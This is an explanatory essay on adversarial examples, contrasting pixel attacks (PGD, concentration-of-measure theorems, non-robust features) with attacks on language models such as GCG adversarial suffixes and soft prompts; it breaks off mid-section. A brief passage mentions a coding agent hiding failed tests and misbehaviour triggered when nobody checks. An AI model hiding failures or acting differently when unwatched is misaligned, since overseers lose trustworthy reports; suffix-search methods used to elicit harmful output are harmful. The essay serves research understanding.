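# Adversarial vulnerability in continuous pixel spaces and in discrete text and action spaces

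## Adversarial inputs in images and in text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has searched for to make a machine-learning model behave wrongly. In the classic case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values too slightly for a person to notice, but an image classifier mislabels it. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term for such images, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019). Researchers later applied the idea to text, first against networks that classify passages or answer questions about them, then against language models and the agents built on them, which read material and act on it.

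### How an image attack works

A classifier takes an image $x$ and returns a probability for each possible label. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that measures how badly the model, with weights $\theta$, does on an image whose correct label is $y$. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to $y$, which is close to zero when that probability is near one and grows as the probability falls. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise it.

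An attacker can use the gradient, a list with one entry per adjustable number, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. A standard input for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients, can compute all 150,528 entries in one backward pass through the network. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, and would have to measure the gradient by nudging the numbers one at a time and querying the model after each nudge. It is often easier to attack a substitute model and hope that the result transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target.

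Without a limit the problem is trivial, since anyone can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore wrote the attack as a constrained maximization:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $S$ is the set of allowed changes, called the perturbation budget. The most common budget limits the change to each pixel value, so that $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ for all $i$. A typical $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, or eight brightness levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

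Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves this by repeating one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

A colour value might start at 100 in the original photograph and reach 107 after earlier steps. If its gradient entry is positive, raising the value increases the loss, so a step size $\alpha$ of two levels moves it to 109. The budget allows only 92 to 108, so the projection $\Pi$ puts it back to 108. The sign function ignores the size of each gradient entry, so a value with little effect on the loss moves as far as one with a large effect. Each step updates all 150,528 values at once, and a few dozen steps are usually enough.

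This could fail because the loss has many local maxima, and PGD could get stuck at a low one. To check, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. That doesn't rule out an isolated input with a much higher loss, but it suggests that an attacker with gradients can usually find a high-loss input from a random starting point.

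### Tokens, embeddings and activations

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, units such as words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is often in the thousands. From there on, the model computes with continuous values. Each layer updates one vector per token position, and these internal vectors are called activations. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a thesis from ETH Zürich, describes the process as a running sum in which an attention step adds information from earlier positions, and a second step transforms each position separately and adds the result.

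Text is discrete only at the model's input, where each token is looked up in an embedding table. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding as easily as with respect to a pixel. The gradient is harder to use on text, though, because moving an embedding slightly along it gives a vector that corresponds to no token, whereas changing a pixel value by one level gives another valid pixel value.

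How empty the space between tokens is has been easiest to measure in small models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbour, taking the largest difference in any single coordinate. The median distance was 0.106 and the smallest 0.030, thirty times the perturbation of 0.001 that the same work uses as a small step. BERT-tiny is hardly representative of current systems, but measurements on larger ones point the same way. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) examined GPT-2 and two models with seven billion parameters, and concluded that most of the embedding space is not near a token in any meaningful sense. Angles tell a similar story. In eight pretrained models that *LLaCO* (2026) surveyed, between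 94.8% and 99.9% of token pairs had a cosine similarity within 0.1 of zero, so their embeddings point in nearly perpendicular directions. (Random directions in a space that large would also be nearly perpendicular, so this is less a special feature of language than a consequence of having so much room.)

An attacker who can write vectors directly into the model may skip the lookup. A soft prompt is a sequence of optimized vectors that takes the place of token embeddings and, as *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) puts it formally, need not correspond to any tokens. Gradient descent then works much as it does on images. Someone who can only type must get back to text, and the natural idea is to round each vector to the nearest token:

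$$\text{token}(v) = \arg\min_{w \in V} D(E(w), v)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary, $E(w)$ the embedding of token $w$ and $D$ a distance, a map that *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) defines in these terms.

Rounding optimized vectors to the nearest tokens tends to destroy their effect. Akar optimized vectors that made a model answer in German when appended to a question, but the effect disappeared after rounding. A search over real tokens in the same thesis found suffixes that produced German answers almost perfectly, so text solutions existed, but rounding the continuous solution did not find one.

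Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, show why the nearest token is a poor guide. They trained soft prompts to reproduce the skills of models with additional training. Across six models, 84% to 100% of the vectors still had their starting token as nearest neighbour after training, although in five of the six they had moved far from it. In one mathematics experiment, the soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between a model's predictions and those of its further-trained version, while written instructions with the same intent closed at most 2.1%. Only a handful of instructions were tested, so some unusual string of text might do better.

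### The size of the two problems

Suppose an attacker can append an adversarial suffix of 20 tokens to a prompt, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000. There are $32{,}000^{20}$ possible suffixes, about $10^{90}$. People often cite numbers like this to explain why attacking text is hard. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) describes choosing a suffix as a combinatorial problem with exponentially many solutions, one that arguably takes too much computation to solve repeatedly during training.

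But the image attacker faces a far larger space. A budget of eight levels up or down leaves 17 whole-number settings for each colour value, which gives $17^{150{,}528}$, or roughly $10^{185{,}000}$, possible images. The attacker doesn't need to enumerate them, because the gradient stays informative across a small step. In text, the gradient at the current token gives a linear approximation, and even the nearest other token is far enough away that the approximation may be badly wrong.

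The local problem in text is much smaller than $10^{90}$. Twenty positions with 31,999 alternatives each make about 640,000 single-token swaps. At a thousand trials a second, testing them all would take over ten minutes for one step of the search. Methods such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) instead use the gradient to shortlist swaps and test only a sample. Testing single swaps can miss pairs of tokens that work only together, and there are nearly 200 billion ways to change two tokens at once.

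### Discreteness, size and meaning

Explanations of why text differs from images tend to conflate several problems. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG, attributes the difficulty of attacking text to discrete tokens, which both limit the attacker's effective options and make the search computationally hard. Those are separate problems, and the need to preserve meaning is a third.

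Discreteness here means the absence of small steps. Stored images are also discrete, since each colour value is a whole number, but a colour value of 107 behaves like a blend of 106 and 108. Token number 107 has no such relation to tokens 106 and 108 in the vocabulary list. If discreteness is the main obstacle to attacking text models, a better search algorithm could overcome it without any change to the model.

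Size is how much of the input the attacker controls. Twenty tokens from that vocabulary carry about 300 bits of choice, while the image budget carries about 615,000. This is a crude measure, because a bit of pixel noise and a bit of text need not have the same influence on a model, but the difference is large enough that a short suffix and a full image are hardly comparable. The gap isn't inherent to the medium, since an attacker who controls some 41,000 tokens, say in a long document that an agent reads, has as many bits as the image attacker. Soft prompts complicate the comparison because they change both discreteness and size. They remove the discreteness, but 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers each also give the attacker 81,920 continuous values, so a soft prompt that succeeds where text fails may do so because it is continuous or because it is larger.

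An adversarial change must preserve the input's meaning. For images, a limit on how much the pixels can change serves as a proxy for this. Within that limit, a person would still see a cat, so the label "cat" is still correct. Text has no equally convenient proxy. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the example of deleting a negation word, which changes only a few characters but reverses the sentiment of a sentence, so a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake.

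Whether an attacker must limit changes to the input depends on the goal. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a chatbot should never produce certain harmful outputs, whatever the input, so research on attacks that elicit them usually sets no bound on the input. The suffix can be gibberish as long as the request next to it stays intact. An attack on a film-review classifier does have to limit its changes, so we can infer little about one setting from results in the other.

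All of this concerns discrete inputs. Discrete outputs are a different matter, and the classic image attack already has them: a class label is as discrete as a word. They cause no trouble there because the attacker works on the loss, which depends smoothly on the probabilities behind the label. For a language model the corresponding loss is

$$-\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

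for a target of $H$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_H$, and it is equally smooth in the probabilities. Difficulty begins when the model commits to one output and that choice affects what comes next. A game-playing program makes a move and the opponent replies; a software agent runs a command and reads the result. The gradient of a single prediction doesn't pass through the opponent or the computer, whether the program's inputs are pixels, board positions or text.

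### The image record as a precedent

Defences for image classifiers have a poor record. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, count more than 50 defences from leading machine-learning venues that later researchers bypassed with attacks adapted to them. The more robust approach is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks generated against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues used it in 2017 to reach 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which was a real advance at the time. Rando and colleagues consider even the problem of small pixel changes largely unsolved.

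Zou and colleagues question whether training a capable model first and repairing its unwanted behaviour afterwards is viable if attacks on language models follow the same pattern as in vision. They take the vision precedent as a reason to look for alternatives. This inference depends on image classifiers failing for a reason that also applies to text models. If classifiers fail because an attacker can combine 150,000 tiny changes to an image, the precedent is much weaker, since a short string of tokens doesn't allow that. If they fail because training constrains a model only on inputs like those it covers, the cause has little to do with pixels and could also apply to text.

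The weakness of early text attacks doesn't settle whether language models are harder to fool than image classifiers. Schwinn and colleagues note that automated attacks typically succeeded well under 100% of the time even against undefended language models, while white-box attacks on undefended image classifiers almost always succeeded. But human attackers outperformed the algorithms, so the automated searches were missing adversarial inputs that existed. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that the attacks of the time made models look more robust than they were, which is probably right given the human attackers' results.

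Adversarial images also differ from the misalignment they are supposed to be evidence for. An adversarial example is an input chosen to force an error, such as a doctored image of a bus that a classifier labels an ostrich. The error doesn't show that the classifier has unintended aims. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend, whether or not anyone is attacking it, as when a coding agent routinely hides failed tests from its users. Benchmarks can blur this distinction. Schwinn and colleagues mention tests that count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, even for models that do it on request because their developers never trained them not to.

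The two problems overlap when training has suppressed a behaviour on every input developers tried, but not on some they did not try. Adversarial search is one way to look for those inputs. For a misaligned agent, however, the trigger might be an ordinary circumstance, such as a sign that nobody is checking its work. That trigger would turn up in normal use, so the difficulty of searching over tokens would offer no protection.

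## What theory says about vulnerability in pixel space

Theorists attribute adversarial images to several causes. Some blame networks' near-linear response to small changes, and others blame the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A third group points to the training data, on which a classifier can do better by using patterns that people can't see. Under a proposal from March 2026, the cause is the size of the region of image space that a network assigns to each class. Only some of these explanations depend on very small changes to the input, which are possible with pixels but not with tokens.

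### Local linearity

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. A change $\delta$ to the image shifts the score by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$. An attacker who may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$ does best by moving every input the full distance in the direction of its weight's sign. If there are $n$ inputs and the average weight has size $m$, the shift is

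$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n.$$

For an ImageNet picture with a budget of eight brightness levels, moving each input in the direction that increases a linear model's output raises that output by $8/255 \times 150{,}528 \approx 4{,}722$ times the average absolute weight. If each input instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, the contributions mostly cancel. The change in output then has an expected value of zero and, if the weights are all about equally large, a typical size of $8/255 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12$ times the average absolute weight. The aligned change therefore has about 388 times the effect of the random one.

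Whether a shift of 4,722 is large depends on how much the score varies between ordinary images, whose scores are also sums of 150,528 terms. If you enlarge an image by copying each pixel, its ordinary score grows as fast as the attacker's shift, so the attacker gains nothing from the extra pixels. The argument works only if natural images line up poorly with the weights, unlike the attacker's change, which lines up perfectly.

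Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave approximately like weighted sums near any given image. They tested this with a single step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, a large step of a quarter of the brightness range made one network misclassify 89.4% of test images. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with 86.2% still misclassified. This fits the arithmetic, since random noise almost never points in the harmful direction. Training on the attacks cut the error rate to 17.9%.

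The linear account is too simple, though. Many networks are built from pieces that are each exactly linear, so one can count the pieces between an image and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many pieces, with more along the attack direction than along random ones. These networks are therefore not exactly linear near an image, although neighbouring pieces could still have similar slopes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) also note, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. PGD also beats the single-step attack, which it shouldn't if the slope stays constant. The linear account explains why attacks that need little computation work at all, but probably not the whole vulnerability.

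Tanay and Griffin (2016) offered a rival account in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can tilt its boundary along the directions of low variation without making more mistakes on natural images, and the boundary then runs very close to them. On this view, vulnerability depends less on the number of input dimensions than on how much training leaves the boundary free to tilt.

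### Concentration of measure

In a space with many dimensions, a set that takes up a moderate share of the volume lies close to almost every point. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If it applies to images, almost every image may be close to one that the classifier gets wrong, even if those errors are rare.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, presents a classification task where every quantity is known. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network must tell which sphere a point is on. After training on 50 million points, one network made no errors on 20 million random test points. PGD still found misclassified points on the inner sphere itself, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison,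 the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

"Adversarial Spheres" proves that a model classifying points on two concentric spheres in $n$ dimensions can't keep its errors far from typical points without making fewer errors. If the model classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere, which has radius 1, correctly, with $p$ at least one half but below one, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this expression is $2.33/22.4 \approx 0.10$. To double this bound, the model would have to cut its errors from one in a hundred to about one in 600,000.

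Images lack the perfect symmetry of the spheres, so Gilmer and colleagues also checked MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. MNIST classifiers are therefore more fragile than their error rate requires.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general theorem for images whose $n$ values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images to class $c$. Draw an image at random from that class. With probability at least

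$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

either the classifier already gets it wrong, or an image within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ receives a different label. (The exponent here follows a later correction; the original statement of the theorem has $2\pi$.) $U_c$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, on a scale where images spread evenly over the whole space have density 1. The theorem covers any distribution with a finite $U_c$, but it guarantees something useful only if $U_c$ is not enormous.

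For evenly spread images, $U_c = 1$, and a distance of 1 gives a probability of 99.3%. Spread over 150,528 values, a distance of 1 typically changes each value by two-thirds of a brightness level. No classifier could be robust to such small changes on these images, but evenly spread images look like television static rather than photographs.

The result also depends on how one measures the change. The bound gives no useful guarantee for the usual per-pixel budget. For example, if a classifier checks only whether one pixel value is above or below one half, a change of 8/255 can flip its answer on only about 6% of uniformly distributed images. Shafahi and colleagues also proved a version for attackers who may change $k$ values arbitrarily, in which the bound becomes $1 - 2U_c e^{-k^2/n}$. For uniformly distributed images, changing 893 of the 150,528 values is enough to raise this bound to 99%.

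Real image classes are far from evenly spread. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that holds all the images of a class. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, the average box fills roughly $10^{-35{,}000}$ of the full space. At densities that high, the probability that the theorem guarantees falls below zero. The study used only about 30,000 altered copies of 300 photographs per class, which probably makes the boxes too small, but the exponent would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the theorem to apply.

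Human vision also suggests that natural images don't meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem covers every classifier, including a person sorting photographs. If natural images met its assumptions, changes too small to notice would regularly alter what people see, and mostly they don't. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) started from this observation in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* and proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in an exponentially small part of the space. This condition isn't sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small part, but a robust classifier does exist if the classes are also far enough apart.

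Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so the evidence on human robustness comes mostly from perturbations optimized against machines. Perturbations optimized against human vision might fool people more often. Still, people resist the perturbations that defeat machines, so not every classifier has to be vulnerable to them.

However, Pal and colleagues give no general method for finding the robust classifier whose existence they prove. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. It raises the possibility that robust classifiers exist but available algorithms can't find them efficiently, which would make the obstacle computational rather than geometric.

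Experiments on image size also suggest that training contributes to vulnerability. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged after adjusting for the larger image. But normally trained networks became much easier to fool. Adversarially trained networks followed the theory, tolerating twice the distance whenever the image's width doubled. Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with about 3,100 values each, and found the photographs far easier to attack. If the number of dimensions were the main cause, the two should have been about equally vulnerable.

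Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large photographs to several sizes, so the larger versions contained real detail instead of copied pixels. For an adversarially trained network on the seed photographs, an attack that succeeded 90% of the time needed a typical change of up to about 4.0 brightness levels at 64 by 64 pixels, but only 1.7 at 400 by 400. They found the same trend across other networks and datasets, but leave open whether the images or the networks cause it.

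Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied the concentration argument to images with random noise added. This version needs no assumptions about how natural images are distributed, because the distribution of the noise is known exactly. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per value, about 25 brightness levels, and a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Then at least half of the copies lie within $0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23$ of an error, whereas the noise has a length of about 39. So a classifier that fails occasionally under heavy noise must have errors very close to most noisy images. This seems the most useful of the concentration results, because one can measure its premise on a real classifier. As Ilyas and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain why the classifier fails under noise.

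### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues moved the cause from geometry to the training data. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\, f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change:

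$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in S} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

for some $\gamma > 0$. A useful feature that fails this test for every $\gamma \ge 0$ is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so it gives a classifier no reason to prefer the shape of an ear to a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well. An attacker can then reverse the texture while the ear stays as it was.

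Their main experiment tested whether such features exist in real photographs. They took CIFAR-10 images, perturbed each one slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with cats labelled as dogs, for example. They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. When they chose the new classes at random, the network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

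Some of that accuracy could come from visible features that still correlated slightly with the new labels. A second version of the experiment therefore gave each class a fixed wrong label, which made the visible features misleading. The new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also applied to unperturbed images.

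They also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images gave 48.2% accuracy under attacks within a Euclidean distance of 0.25, compared with 4.5% after training on the originals, so changing only the data removed a good part of the vulnerability.

I think this is the best experimental evidence for any of the explanations, but it doesn't show that all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that randomly initialized convolutional networks have adversarial examples too, and describes earlier proofs that a single gradient step can find them in other random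 networks. An untrained network has learned no features from data, so its vulnerability must come from its structure. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust features are generally useful, since Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from supervised classifiers.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at everything a network accepts as a member of a class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for class $c$ as

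$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\},$$

the set of all images with $D$ values that the network assigns to the class with over 90% confidence. To sample from it, they start with an image of random noise, take gradient steps that raise the probability of the class, clip each pixel value back to the allowed range, and stop once the probability passes 90%. Then they repeat this from new noise, up to a million times.

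They estimate the dimension of the resulting cloud of images in two ways. The participation ratio comes from the variances $\lambda_j$ along the cloud's principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

It equals $D$ if the cloud spreads equally in all directions and 1 if it spreads along a single line. The nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distances to its two closest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

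| Images | Natural photographs of a class | Standard network | Most robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 values), participation ratio | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 250 |
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours | about 20 | at least 500 | at least 150 |
| ImageNet (150,528 values), participation ratio | about 20 | over 130,000 | |

Salvatore and colleagues lead with a comparison of 3,060 dimensions against about 20, which mixes the two measures. The gap is larger on the participation ratio alone, at 3,060 against 10. They argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network classifies exponentially more images as cats than people do. Its cat region fills so much of the space that any photograph of a dog will be close to it.

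A simplified model makes the link between dimension and distance precise. Replace the manifold by a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre, and pick a random image. The expected squared distance between them is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2,$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The sixth comes from the variance of the difference between two random pixel values, which is 1/12 + 1/12. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds this amount, because the image can't get any closer in that direction. With $D = 3{,}072$, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid has a first term of about 509, and a 3,060-dimensional one has a first term of 2.

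The second term, which depends on the radii, also matters. With radii chosen to roughly match the estimated volume of a real network's region, Salvatore and colleagues give a squared distance of about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a squared length of about 3. Even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is therefore about four times farther away than a standard attack can reach, so the model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

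They then tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by accuracy under attack. Networks with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional manifolds, and random noise had to be changed more to reach them. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. Most of the sampled images still looked like noise, but in the most robust networks, some classes with the lowest-dimensional manifolds produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer.

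The correlation is clear, but I doubt that the dimension figures mean what they appear to mean. The same formula applied to a million images of random noise would give a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size. (With $N$ samples, the expected value is roughly $D/(1 + D/N)$.) Those are almost exactly the figures for standard networks. The search starts from noise, and if it has to change each image only slightly, the samples keep the spread of the noise. The result does establish that a standard network's cat region is close to nearly every noise image, but this closeness is the vulnerability itself, measured from noise, more than an independent cause of it. The same problem affects the correlation between dimension and distance, because a search that travels further keeps less of the original noise.

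The claim that each region fills most of the space can't be literally true either, because no image can have over 90% confidence for two classes at once. The ten CIFAR-10 regions therefore don't overlap, and on average each has at most a tenth of the volume. But a region can be small and still be near almost every possible image. The inequality behind Shafahi and colleagues' theorem implies that any set with a tenth of the volume lies within a distance of about 0.5 of at least half of all possible images, and even a set with $10^{-20}$ of the volume lies within 3.7 of half of them.

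The comparison underestimates how many images a person would call a cat. Salvatore and colleagues sampled everything the network would accept, but for people they used only natural photographs. People also recognize cats in drawings, negatives and photographs with heavy static, which the sample leaves out. Nobody has measured how much larger the full human set is, but I still expect it to be far smaller than the network's, because people looking at the network's samples mostly see noise.

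The evidence across networks is also correlational. Robust networks are robust mostly because of adversarial training, which pushes the boundaries between classes away from the training images. That could both lower the measured dimension and raise accuracy under attack, without either causing the other. The paper includes no experiment that lowers the dimension directly to test whether robustness increases. One of the 18 networks also fits the theory poorly. It kept 43% accuracy under attack although its frog region had a participation ratio of 3,016, nearly that of a network with no robustness. Salvatore and colleagues do answer the objection that noise images are irrelevant to attacks on photographs. For the one class they report, distances from photographs closely tracked distances from noise and were slightly shorter.

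### Small steps and many dimensions

The linear explanation depends most on continuity, because a deep network is at best roughly linear, and only near a given input. The prediction can therefore hold for a change of eight brightness levels and fail for a change of a whole token. If a classifier just added up a weight per word, an attacker wouldn't need small steps and could choose the best replacement at each position separately. The explanation also needs many inputs. In the example with equal weights, an aligned change beats a random one by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 388 for an ImageNet picture but only 4.5 for 20 inputs.

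Concentration of measure requires many dimensions, but the change to each pixel need not be small. In the version where the attacker replaces $k$ pixel values, the new values can be anything, so similar results are possible for strings of tokens. Concentration also requires a distribution spread widely over the space, and natural images do not meet that condition.

In principle, non-robust features can exist without many input dimensions or inputs that can change in small steps. They require only a pattern that predicts the label in the training data and an attack budget large enough to reverse that pattern. Many dimensions leave room for more such patterns, and small steps make them easier to reverse unnoticed, but a text classifier that relies on a stray word has the same weakness.

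Salvatore and colleagues think their conclusion likely extends to language, with exponentially many gibberish strings leading a model to any given next token. They may be right, but their experiments don't test this. Even with CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, they held the caption fixed and searched over pixels. Their method relies on gradient steps through a continuous space and Euclidean distances within it. To test the claim on text, one would instead have to measure what share of all strings produces a given response and how many token swaps separate an ordinary prompt from the nearest such string.

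## What theory says about vulnerability in token space

The linear explanation for adversarial images is weakened the most in token space, because tokens can't be changed in small steps. The explanations based on concentration of measure and on training data both have versions for strings. Strings also raise the question of whether enough different inputs exist to produce a given output or internal state at all, which hardly arises for images.

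### Concentration on strings

The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. Replacing "cat" with either "dog" or "kitten" in a sentence counts as one change, because the distance doesn't depend on what the words mean.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, applied concentration of measure to this distance. Their result covers product distributions, in which each token is random and independent of all the others. Let $S$ be the set of strings that a classifier gets wrong, $\mu(S)$ the probability of drawing one, and $S_b$ the set of strings within $b$ replacements of $S$. For strings of $n$ tokens,

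$$\mu(S_b) \ge 1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\mu(S)}.$$

If a classifier gets 1% of all 1,000-token strings wrong, at least half of all such strings are within 73 token replacements of one it gets wrong, and 99% are within 96.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose each token in a 1,000-token string is A or B with equal probability, and the classifier fails on strings with 537 or more As, which is about 1% of them. The number of As averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 16, which is half the square root of 1,000. A typical string therefore needs only 37 Bs replaced with As to make the classifier fail. The general bound is looser because it holds for every set of failures.

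The share of tokens that must be replaced to cause an error shrinks as inputs get longer. For strings of 100,000 tokens, 960 replacements (under 1% of the text) are enough to cause an error in 99% of cases. For strings of 20 tokens, the same guarantee takes 14 replacements, which is most of the string.

Mahloujifar and colleagues count an error only if the classifier's answer is wrong for the changed string itself. They don't require that string to keep the original's meaning, and after 96 replacements it usually wouldn't.

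Language is far from a product distribution. After "the United States of", the next word is nearly certain, whereas independent draws would produce word salad, the textual counterpart of television static. Dependence matters because it can keep groups of likely strings far apart. Imagine a collection in which 99% of documents are English and 1% German, and a classifier that fails on exactly the German ones. Its error rate is 1%, as before, but turning an English document into a German one means replacing nearly every word. (The classifier may well fail on half-translated documents too, but those never occur in the collection, so its error rate carries no information about them.)

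Dependence doesn't always prevent concentration, though. Mahloujifar and colleagues list random orderings of $n$ items as a case where concentration still occurs, even though each item's position depends on the others. Whether natural text concentrates depends on how far its dependencies extend, which can't be determined from the definition alone.

If someone attacks a language model by appending $n$ independently drawn random tokens to a fixed request, the suffix meets the theorem's condition because it follows a product distribution, however structured the request is. Ford and colleagues did the same with images by adding random noise. Suppose that only one random suffix in $10^{20}$ makes the model misbehave. With 1,000 tokens, at least half of all suffixes are within 217 token replacements of one that does. With 20 tokens, the bound is 31 replacements, which exceeds the length of the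 suffix, so it guarantees nothing.

The theorem doesn't identify which tokens to replace. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) partly addresses this with attacks that find nearby errors on product distributions in polynomial time, so discrete inputs don't by themselves make the search intractable. The attacks require errors to have a probability of at least one over some polynomial in $n$. When errors are that common, an attacker who can choose the whole suffix has little need for these attacks, because drawing suffixes at random would soon produce a failure. The search becomes hard at error rates like $10^{-20}$.

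### Words that predict a label by chance

The explanation from training data carries over to text more directly. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) attributes discrete adversarial examples to spurious token correlations. The training set has a large vocabulary but a finite number of texts, so some words unrelated to the label appear more often in one class by chance. In the paper's example, "definitely" appears more often in positive reviews. If "certainly" shows no such pattern, an attacker can swap one for the other and shift the prediction without changing the meaning.

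The size of the effect follows from sampling error. Let a neutral word have the same probability $p$ in both classes, which contain $D_0$ and $D_1$ words. The logarithm of the ratio between its two observed frequencies is roughly normal, with mean zero and variance

$$\sigma^2 = \left(\frac{1}{D_0} + \frac{1}{D_1}\right)\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right).$$

Among $V$ such words, the expected number whose log-ratio exceeds a threshold $\gamma$ is $V\,(1 - \Phi(\gamma/\sigma))$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.

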